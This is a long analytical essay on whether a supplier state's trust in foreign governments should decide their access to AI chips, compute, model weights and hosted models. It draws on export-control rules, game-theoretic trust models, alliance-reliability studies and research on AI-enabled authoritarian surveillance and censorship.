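# Whether State Trustworthiness Should Shape International AI Restrictions and Access Policy

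## The question and the argument behind it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few products made in a handful of countries, whose governments and companies decide who abroad may have them. They treat some buyers more strictly than others. An American exporter can ship leading AI chips to a data centre in Germany without a licence, so long as the centre rents little of its computing power to Chinese firms, but needs a US government licence to ship the same chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. Washington has allowed some sales to China of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, but has never granted Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Governments have begun to treat AI models the same way. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer,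 to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models.

Officials and companies often justify such differences in access by how much they can trust the receiving state. Trustworthiness here means how far others can rely on a state to use a capability as promised, keep it secure, and honor its promises even when it would benefit from breaking them. The question is whether trustworthiness should determine who gets access.

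In practice, trustworthiness is only one of the things that shape access policy. American companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, approved 879,868 of them, according to congressional committee figures reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. A government that went by trust alone would probably not have approved those two buyers. Approval does not guarantee delivery, however, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in its third quarter. The Straits Times interpreted the H200 decision as a sign of the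 personal relationship between President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

### What a supplier can withhold, and what it can take back

Governments and companies can restrict five things: chipmaking tools, chips, rented computing power, the weights of a trained model, and access to a model that stays on someone else's servers. These differ in how easily a supplier can withhold them and how easily it can withdraw them later. Ease of withdrawal matters more for trust, because a supplier that can cut a customer off next week needs to know little about how that customer will behave in five years, while one that hands over something permanent has to judge the customer correctly beforehand.

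The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and each is the size of a bus, so sales are easy to refuse. A delivered machine keeps running, but it needs maintenance and parts, so the seller keeps some hold over it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the company argues for tighter controls on China, counts the servicing of older lithography machines among the loopholes to close. US policy has targeted tools and chips together. BIS describes its rules of 2022 and 2023 as restricting both China's ability to buy advanced chips and its ability to make them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these controls. The rule named in the title lets the US require licenses for goods that foreign factories make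 with American technology.

That device matters for chips because the companies that design them mostly don't make them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the leading AI chips sold on the open market, and TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan. The US government can block a sale through the designer and also has some control over what leaves the Taiwanese factory. Once a chip has left, however, nobody can recall it, and chips are small enough to smuggle. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, as Anthropic's paper notes. Diversion means moving a controlled item, or its use, to a buyer who could not lawfully have obtained it. After a sale, the US has only legal control, which works only if the owner complies or someone detects a violation. Under the US rule that took effect on 19 November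 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new licence if the centre starts to use them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A company can use compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, from another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, so it seemed that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this demand to the sudden appearance of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and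 Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. The November 2026 rule is a response, and BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop anyone getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A data centre can end a lease at short notice, which makes rented compute much easier to withdraw than a chip, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. A developer with good enough security can keep its weights on its own servers, but some developers, prominently Chinese ones, choose to publish theirs. Once weights have been leaked or published, no government can recall them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares this with the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge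 spread through academic papers and open-source software. The US government put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control in January 2025, announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the control in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Hosted access is the layer a supplier can most easily take back. The user sends questions to a model on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and never holds a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the developer's home state can withdraw this access within days and without notice. But closing an account does not retrieve the outputs its owner has already collected. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

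Very few states can withhold access in this way. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In most of the disputes so far, the United States is the supplier state, the one that has jurisdiction over the makers and can therefore grant or withdraw access. China could do the same with its own companies' models.

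### Licences, end users and end uses

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before supplying a listed item, or before supplying it for a listed use or to a listed user. Each licence permits a particular transaction, and the chance of getting one depends a good deal on how officials review the application. They refuse by default under a presumption of denial, but have no default answer under case-by-case review. In January 2026 the US government allowed case-by-case review of H200 chip exports to China for applicants who meet extra security requirements, according to a Reuters report relayed in 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*.

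The simplest controls are based on destination, but even these can depend on who is buying. Under the November 2026 rule, a shipment of advanced chips to Singapore needs a licence if the recipient is a Singaporean company but generally doesn't if it is an American one, though the supplier must report the sale every month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An end-user control depends explicitly on the recipient. The United States already restricted advanced chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). An end-use control depends on what the recipient does with the item, with building missiles a standard example.

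BIS classes its new limit on rented compute as an end-use control, but the label is a little misleading because the rule rests mostly on a judgement about states and only in small part on one about conduct. The restricted "use" is providing compute above a set threshold to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A German company could rent the same chips for the same calculations without triggering the licence requirement. One exception depends on use alone. Holland & Knight note that compute serving only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks and suggests products or content, is exempt if the parties file a report, so a Chinese retailer can rent chips for that purpose.

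### Six premises

Those who want trustworthiness to decide access rarely spell out everything they rely on. The full argument has six premises.

1. States differ in trustworthiness, and outsiders can judge the difference in advance.
2. The less trusted states would do harms with powerful AI that others would not.
3. The lists that governments use in practice pick out those states.
4. Restriction keeps the capability from them.
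5. The harm that restriction prevents exceeds its cost, including any advantage it hands to rivals.
6. The states that do the sorting are entitled to do it, and no rule applied alike to all states would do as well.

If all six premises hold, supplier states should sort their customers by trustworthiness. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 53% (0.9^6). The premises aren't independent and most are matters of degree, so the figure only illustrates how the conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise sounds reasonable.

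The first premise doesn't require certainty about any government. A supplier could act on a modest difference in risk if the possible harm were large enough. It would then have to weigh an uncertain harm against fairly certain drawbacks, and the argument would depend more on the fifth premise.

The second is a comparison. The argument depends on harms that trusted states would not commit themselves, so showing that an authoritarian state could use AI to repress its citizens or attack its neighbours is not enough. (An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power in a free election and face no effective check from courts, press or opposition.) Anthropic's version of the argument is that rulers have always depended on human enforcers, that powerful AI may end this dependence, and that elected governments should therefore set the rules for the technology.

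Much of the trouble with the third premise comes from confusing trust with being on the supplier's side. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described an American school of thought that would share the best AI only with a small club of allies. The club excluded India, a democracy, along with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because of weaker alignment with US interests and closer ties to US adversaries. Rivalry also influences restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, civilian as well as military. A government may have good reasons to hold back an economic competitor, but those reasons are separate from trust and would apply even to a perfectly honest competitor.

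The fourth and fifth premises need separate testing at each layer. Restriction might work well for lithography machines and badly for model weights, and a control that keeps chips out of a country may still do more harm than good if it speeds up that country's own chip industry.

The sixth combines two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true. A state may have the right to refuse anyone its own companies' products and still be wrong to do so if applying one rule to everyone would prevent the same harm with less resentment.

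The policy implications depend on which part of the argument fails. If only the lists are wrong, the remedy is better lists. If restriction fails at one layer, a government can drop it there and keep it elsewhere. If a uniform rule would work as well, the restrictions may remain without sorting states by trustworthiness. If nobody can judge trustworthiness in advance, or if less trusted states would behave no worse than others, trust should not shape the policy, though there may be other grounds for caution.

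### Who holds which view

One camp wants democracies to lead in AI and supports export controls to protect that lead. Anthropic belongs to this camp and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It also has a commercial interest in the controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. This camp accepts most or all of the six premises.

A second camp wants to sell American technology widely because it believes controls make American firms lose markets and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Huang was its most vocal advocate until he lost his post in November 2026. Winter-Levy found that it also includes chipmakers, venture capital firms and many analysts who expect slower progress in AI. Its members mostly dispute premises 4 and 5, and their interest in the outcome is as plain as Anthropic's.

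A third camp, harder to find in the American debate, would bind every state to the same rules and so rejects the last part of premise 6. In Winter-Levy's classification, the closest group promotes international safety and security standards, and he placed it among those who want to use AI exports as a bargaining tool. Such bargaining could produce common rules, but the state with the chips would still set the terms.

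The states whose trustworthiness is being judged have their own objections. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. These are objections to premises 3 and 6, from a government with an obvious stake. Friendly states have also complained. After the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight, which raises the question of whether the supplier can be trusted.

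Both camps also exist within the US government. In one sentence, the BIS statement on the November rule commits the United States to global adoption of its technology and to keeping sensitive technology from those who would exploit it. The statement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers read this attribution as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

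## What makes a state trustworthy

Whether a supplier should trust a state depends on what it wants the state to do. A government might reliably keep its army from using rented computing power but be very bad at stopping smugglers. Philosophers account for this by treating trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts this with two-place trust, in which A simply trusts B. Officials who call a country "trusted" use the two-place form, without specifying what they trust the country to do.

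In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier worded the three-place form slightly differently: A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion in looking after C, so B can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. She has acted in an untrustworthy way even if she meant well, because nobody asked her to redecorate. A state that imports chips for weather forecasting and then uses them for police surveillance fails in the same way, even if its officials believe that surveillance serves the public.

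### Trust and reliance

Baier also separated trust from reliance. On her account, A trusts B only when A depends on B's good will and accepts the risk that it may not last. Kant took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could set their clocks by them. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he had never walked for their benefit. People can also rely on someone's fear or greed without trusting them. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may rely on potential poisoners' fear of security guards.

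*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier, though often misread as treating every breach of trust as a betrayal, allowed that a trusted person may only let someone down. The distinction is useful for access policy. If a customs service misses a smuggled server, it has let the supplier down, and training or money might fix the problem. Better-trained customs officers won't help if the country's ruler ordered the smuggling, which is a betrayal of the supplier.

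The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that trust could rest on self-interest. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which InterPARES Trust reproduces, he argued that A has reason to trust B when B values their relationship enough to take A's interests into account, which he called "encapsulated interest". A government that hopes to buy a supplier's next generation of chips has this kind of reason to look after the chips it already has.

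Martin Hollis, another philosopher, doubted that self-interest could support trust. Wheeler (2008), a scholar of international relations, explains that Hollis distinguished predicting that people will behave well from trusting them to do what is right. People who keep promises only while it serves their interests will break them once it no longer does, so Hollis thought such promises did not really bind. Wheeler believes this objection also weakens rational-choice theories of trust between states.

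Hollis's objection is weaker than it sounds for access policy, because a supplier mostly needs to predict what the buyer will do. A buyer who behaves well out of fear of losing the next shipment may be good enough. The objection is stronger when the supplier gives something away permanently. A government that has received model weights can keep running the model without the supplier, so it has one less reason to behave well.

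Trust also saves the effort of checking. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) models trust as a strategy in which an agent stops verifying its partner's actions after seeing enough cooperation. Such strategies can do well in the model when checking takes a lot of effort. This helps explain why cooperation does not always indicate trust. Two governments that inspect each other constantly may cooperate for decades with very little trust, because each finds out quickly if the other cheats.

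### How much trust is enough

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust between states as a belief, expressed as a probability, that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state is trustworthy if it really has this preference, regardless of its virtue or form of government.

Take two states that each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and look at the choice from the side of a trustworthy one. It receives:

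- R if both cooperate.
- T if it defects while the other cooperates.
- P if both defect.
- S if it cooperates while the other defects.

Since the state is trustworthy, R is greater than T. It also prefers mutual defection to exploitation by the other side, so P is greater than S. Let p be the probability that the other state is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy partner will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will defect. Cooperation then gives an average payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and defection gives pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is at least as good when

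p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what the state loses by cooperating with an exploiter, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with a trustworthy partner. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, so the state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its partner is trustworthy. If exploitation is much more damaging, with S = −8 and the other values unchanged, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91.

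A supplier that thinks a partner is 80% likely to be trustworthy should cooperate in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the partner is the same. This is a problem for any policy that puts each country on a single list for every product. A supplier can withdraw hosted access but not model weights, so a country might deserve hosted access but not the weights. Inspection can also lower the probability of trustworthiness a supplier should require, because it can catch a breach before it has done its full damage.

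Unlike larger losses, larger benefits lower the threshold. If R rises from 4 to 8 while S stays at −8, the threshold falls back to 10/15, or 0.67. A supplier that looks only at the worst case will refuse some deals that are worth the risk.

Two of the assumptions matter here. The first is that a trustworthy partner will cooperate. It may defect out of fear if it doubts the other side's intentions, and the supplier will then see hostile behaviour from a state that would have preferred to cooperate. The second is that both sides choose at once, which doesn't describe most export decisions. A supplier that refuses a licence gets roughly P whatever the buyer is like, because the buyer has no chance to cooperate or cheat. The supplier should therefore approve the sale if pR + (1 − p)S is at least P, which gives a threshold of (P − S)/(R − S). This is 0.5 with the original numbers and about 0.83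 with S = −8. These thresholds are lower than when both sides choose at once, but they rise with the stakes in the same way.

### How a state can earn trust

States can also change how much others trust them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. His argument challenges offensive realists, who believe that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must plan for the worst.

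*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in a laboratory. A benign player earns 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other player, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating with a defector. A hostile player has the first two payoffs reversed, so it prefers exploitation. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake in the first round.

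Suppose each player starts by thinking there is a one-in-five chance that the other is benign. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up α, whatever the other player does, but may fool a benign partner into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on average. If α is greater than 0.4, the hostile player loses more by pretending than it gains, so it defects at once. A benign player expects to lose 0.6α by cooperating in the first round and to gain 0.4 from cooperation in the second, so it will cooperate if α is below about 0.67.

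First-round cooperation is convincing evidence that a state is benign when the early stakes are between 40% and 67% of the later ones. If states initially see only a one-in-ten chance that the other is benign, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Kydd's main result is that benign states can always find stakes that allow them to identify each other, however suspicious they are at first.

If the model is right, a supplier learns little from good behaviour when hardly anything is at stake. A hostile government would obey the rules for an outdated chip if it expected to get a better one by doing so. The supplier would learn more from a trial in which the buyer was tempted to cheat but could do no more harm than the supplier could tolerate.

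Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance did work best at intermediate stakes. But their participants cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and low initial trust made reassurance considerably harder, contrary to Kydd's theory. Even the most credible signals left participants unsure about each other. Governments, unlike laboratory participants, have intelligence services and years to watch each other. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a distrusted state could get onto a trusted list through talks or trade as easily as the theory implies.

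### Five things that "trusted" can mean

The probability p combines several kinds of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trusting people means relying on them to be both competent and willing, but states require finer distinctions. Officials who call a state trusted may mean any of five things.

Intentions are what the current rulers want to do with the capability. Domestic constraints are the courts, legislatures, journalists and rival politicians who could stop those rulers, or at least expose them, if they broke a promise. The ability to guard the technology depends on customs officers, data-centre security and the state's control over its own companies. US licensing rules treat diversion, one way that guarding can fail, as a separate criterion. Alignment is how closely the state's interests and alliances match the supplier's. Durability is the chance that the promise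 will survive a change of government.

Alignment differs from the other factors because a state can be on the supplier's side without being trustworthy. It may still make cheating less tempting and so improve the forecast of the state's behavior.

A buyer can be strong on some of the five criteria and weak on others. Two hypothetical examples are a friendly autocracy with well-guarded data centres and a democracy with weak customs enforcement.

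| | Friendly autocracy | Democracy with weak customs |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Good by the ruler's own account, but hard to check | Easier to judge from open debate |
| Domestic constraints | Few | Courts, press and opposition |
| Guarding the technology | Strong against thieves and smugglers | Weak at the border |
| Alignment | Close, for as long as the ruler wants it | Depends on the country |
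| Durability | Steady until the ruler changes or changes his mind | Open to revision after any election |

Which buyer is more trustworthy depends on what the supplier fears. A supplier who mainly fears that chips will end up in a third country should prefer the autocracy. One who fears misuse by the buyer's own government should prefer the democracy, since the autocracy's guards answer to the person most able to order the misuse. Good security may even make government misuse a greater danger by keeping out anyone who could report it.

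The type of access matters too. Weak customs enforcement is a serious problem if a state wants to buy physical chips, but it is almost irrelevant if the state only wants to use a hosted model. The democracy could get full hosted access but no large chip shipments until its border controls improved.

Averaging the five into one score would hide this. Suppose the democracy has a 95% chance of meaning well and a 60% chance of keeping the chips from smugglers. The average is 78%, above the 67% threshold in the first worked example. But a supplier needs both, and if they are independent, the chance of both is 57%, which is below the threshold.

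### Does democracy make promises more reliable?

Of the five, domestic constraints and durability are most closely connected with regime type, and democracy can strengthen the first while weakening the second. Voters and courts can punish a leader who breaks a promise, but elections can also replace the leader who made it with one who campaigned against it.

James Fearon gave the classic argument for the first effect in a 1994 article on domestic audiences and international disputes. He modelled a crisis in which two governments can attack, back down or keep escalating at any moment. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers political damage at home, which Fearon called an audience cost, and this damage is greater the longer the crisis has gone on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so its opponent has more reason to believe its threats.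 Fearon suggested that democratic leaders generally face higher audience costs and can therefore signal their intentions more credibly.

Fearon's article is a mathematical argument, not a test on historical cases. In 2008, Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats also face audience costs, because party or military elites can remove them. Even if Fearon is right about democracies, audience costs only deter breaches that the audience notices and cares about. Voters who would punish a president for retreating in a military crisis may not care whether a ministry has misused some rented chips.

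Military alliances offer better evidence about promises, because war tests whether states will keep them when doing so is dangerous. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds compared what treaties required with what their members did when war came, and found that states kept their commitments about 75% of the time. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break theirs. So were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed, which shows that a promise can become less reliable after it is made.

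Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a lower overall rate than earlier research had. States kept only 50% of their commitments, with a much worse record after the Second World War than before it. The data leave out many successes, because an alliance that deters an attacker is never tested in war, so the 50% rate doesn't mean that half of all alliances are worthless.

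Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion from Leeds about regime type. They found that democracies were less reliable at intervening to help their allies. Earlier researchers had inferred from democracies' longer-lasting alliances that they make more reliable allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch pointed out that states use alliances to make their promises more believable, and that a state whose policy changes with each new majority may need formal treaties because its word alone is weak.

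The disagreement partly comes from what each study counted. Leeds read the treaties to see what each state had promised. Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at intervention, and a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking a treaty that didn't cover it. Some of democracies' good record may also come from making more cautious promises. *Careful Commitments*, by Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds, examined alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies tend to accept more limited obligations.

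Geography complicates the comparison further. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, used a statistical model that also accounts for how states develop, and found democracies no more reliable than other regimes. In a later essay on NATO, they explained that democracies tend to cluster in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on them to honour a dangerous promise. Peace may also help to produce democracy, so a simple comparison attributes the effects of a peaceful region to democracy. They pointed to France, which abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies.

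The alliance evidence therefore gives a supplier little reason to assume that a democracy will keep its promises better than an autocracy. It also applies only loosely to AI access, because honoring an alliance means making sacrifices publicly, while honoring a promise not to misuse chips or weights means forgoing something tempting that outsiders may never see. Democracies might still be better at keeping promises of the second kind, because journalists and opposition politicians make secrets harder to keep, but studies of alliances can't settle whether they are.

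### One secret breach and one open exit

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and served as one of its three depositary governments. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof, and the convention gave them no right to inspect. They learned much more in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

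The Soviet rulers intended to cheat, and nobody at home could expose them. A free press or an independent legislature might have done so, although that is hard to prove from one case. For almost two decades, other members of the convention were unknowingly at a disadvantage because they kept cooperating while the Soviet Union cheated.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal very differently. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium out of the country and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was withdrawing and would restore its sanctions.

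Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal argued that it was a bad bargain because some limits would expire and it ignored Iran's missiles. They also noted that the Obama administration had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so the next president was free under American law to leave. For Iran, that freedom made the American promise unreliable. The United States was a democracy with strong courts and an active legislature, but neither institution had a duty to protect the agreement, and it lasted only until a new president opposed it.

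Iran at least knew at once that the deal had failed, and it waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. Early warning reduces the loss, though Iran couldn't recover what it had already given up or the trade it lost when sanctions returned. Similarly, a supplier might plan for a democratic buyer to announce a change of policy after an election, but with a closed autocracy it has to plan for a breach it may not discover for years. Two cases chosen for their difficulty can't show how often either happens.

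The Soviet case also supports Baier's three-place view of trust. Kydd used Mikhail Gorbachev as his main example of successful reassurance. Gorbachev cut his forces and withdrew from Eastern Europe, which an expansionist leader would not have done. This eventually convinced even very suspicious Western observers that Moscow no longer wanted to expand. They were right about the troops, but during the same years Biopreparat was still working on weapons that the Soviet Union had promised not to develop.

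## Why powerful AI might be more dangerous in authoritarian hands

Even if an authoritarian government broke its promises no more often than a democracy, it might do more damage with powerful AI when it did. People who believe this usually give at least one of four reasons. AI could replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order. It could let a ruler with no effective opponents quickly turn new capabilities into weapons. It could make a dictatorship permanent, and it could spread to other repressive governments through exports.

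These harms justify withholding frontier models and the chips used to train them only if the withheld product makes the harm possible. Police cameras, for example, can recognise faces without a frontier model.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

*2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, is the fullest recent policy statement of the argument. It claims that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for everyone else. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled companies near the frontier. Anthropic says its concern extends to any powerful authoritarian state and that it has no quarrel with the Chinese people.

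Much of the evidence is about what the CCP already does. In Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. China's army buys commercial Chinese models, including some from the developer DeepSeek, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. From this evidence, the paper forecasts that frontier AI will make repression cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. It doesn't estimate by how much, and the Xinjiang police built their system before today's frontier models existed.

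The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls and democracies set the norms for AI. In the other, Chinese developers have nearly caught up and the best models help automate repression. These scenarios illustrate the argument but don't add evidence for it.

Anthropic sells frontier models and has a commercial interest in more than the chip controls. It also asks the US government to stop Chinese developers from training on its models' outputs and to promote American AI abroad, and both policies would probably help its sales. This is a reason to look for evidence from people without a commercial stake, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

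The argument about repression would apply equally to a friendly monarchy that buys American chips. Anthropic singles out China because it is both powerful and authoritarian, so part of the case depends on a state's strength rather than its form of government.

### Enforcers who can refuse

Rulers need people to read messages, follow suspects, make arrests and, as a last resort, shoot. Any of these people can refuse, take a bribe or warn the target. In October 1989, the East German authorities assembled police and troops against about 70,000 marchers in Leipzig but held the forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

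Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, because whoever gives an order (the principal) can't be sure that whoever carries it out (the agent) wants the same thing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein lists help with this problem and cheaper surveillance among AI's main advantages to autocrats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a moral version of the argument in an essay that Truex quotes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Amodei thinks that people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain level of cruelty, and that an autocracy run by AI would have no such limit.

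The best evidence that AI strengthens political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with contracts for facial-recognition AI bought by police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

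It was harder to measure whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that already owned more AI. An additional standard deviation of facial-recognition AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools.

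The fall of a quarter applies only to the additional unrest associated with favourable weather, not to unrest overall. The estimate is also imprecise, and in the baseline analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. Prefectures that buy a lot of police AI may differ from others in ways the researchers' checks missed. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

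Their staffing results bear most directly on enforcers. A year after buying facial recognition technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits had desk jobs. The technology seems to have replaced some patrols while still requiring officers to interpret its output, and a desk officer can also leak a file or ignore an alert.

Identifying protesters does not disperse them. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women went on defying the code and that in January 2026 the largest protests since 1979 reached all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed gunmen, and it had no trouble finding enough of them. If reluctance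 to carry out repression is often this weak a limit, using AI to remove it would change less than Amodei fears, and would help most where a ruler's own forces were wavering.

Facial recognition is older and much narrower than the AI models that governments now disagree about exporting. Language models could take over more of the administrative work of repression, such as reading messages, summarising files and suggesting whom to question. The research from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about censorship. TechCrunch reports that older Chinese filters block posts containing listed words, while language models can find even subtle criticism at great scale.

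Human censors remain, however. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, explains that AI makes a first pass and people decide the doubtful cases. He also describes leaked files on the censorship systems that China exports. In these systems, software flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

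Law finds it unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of repression. A Taiwanese research institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military spending of 1,190 billion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, in democracies as well as autocracies. Both could be right if governments use the savings to watch more people.

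A ruler would still need human enforcers unless AI could do the analysts' work reliably and control machines that can use force. Only very advanced systems could do both, and none of this research describes a police force that has them.

### The dictator's information problem

When people are afraid to speak freely, an AI system trained on their data learns what they are willing to say in public. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that machine learning could turn the concentration of information from a long-standing weakness of dictatorships into a strength. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that officials in autocracies falsify any data that affects their careers, and that biased systems would go uncorrected for longer where few people are free to criticise them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked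 up to be* (2023), Farrell described these arguments as plausibility claims and pointed to the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar idea.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social-media site, with a political-sensitivity model from a real Chinese company. He found that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, because people have learned not to write the things it needs to recognise. Accuracy falls most in political crises, when people start saying what they had avoided saying and the government most needs the censor to work. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved the model significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", having earlier called it the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in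 *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

Foreign data only partly solves the problem. Law notes that people in China criticise the government through puns and coded phrases that Chinese speakers abroad don't need. China's rules for its own models may make it worse. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that the government requires every model on the domestic market to censor its answers. Her frequent co-author Molly Roberts added that a model kept from learning about sensitive subjects will be worse at spotting them.

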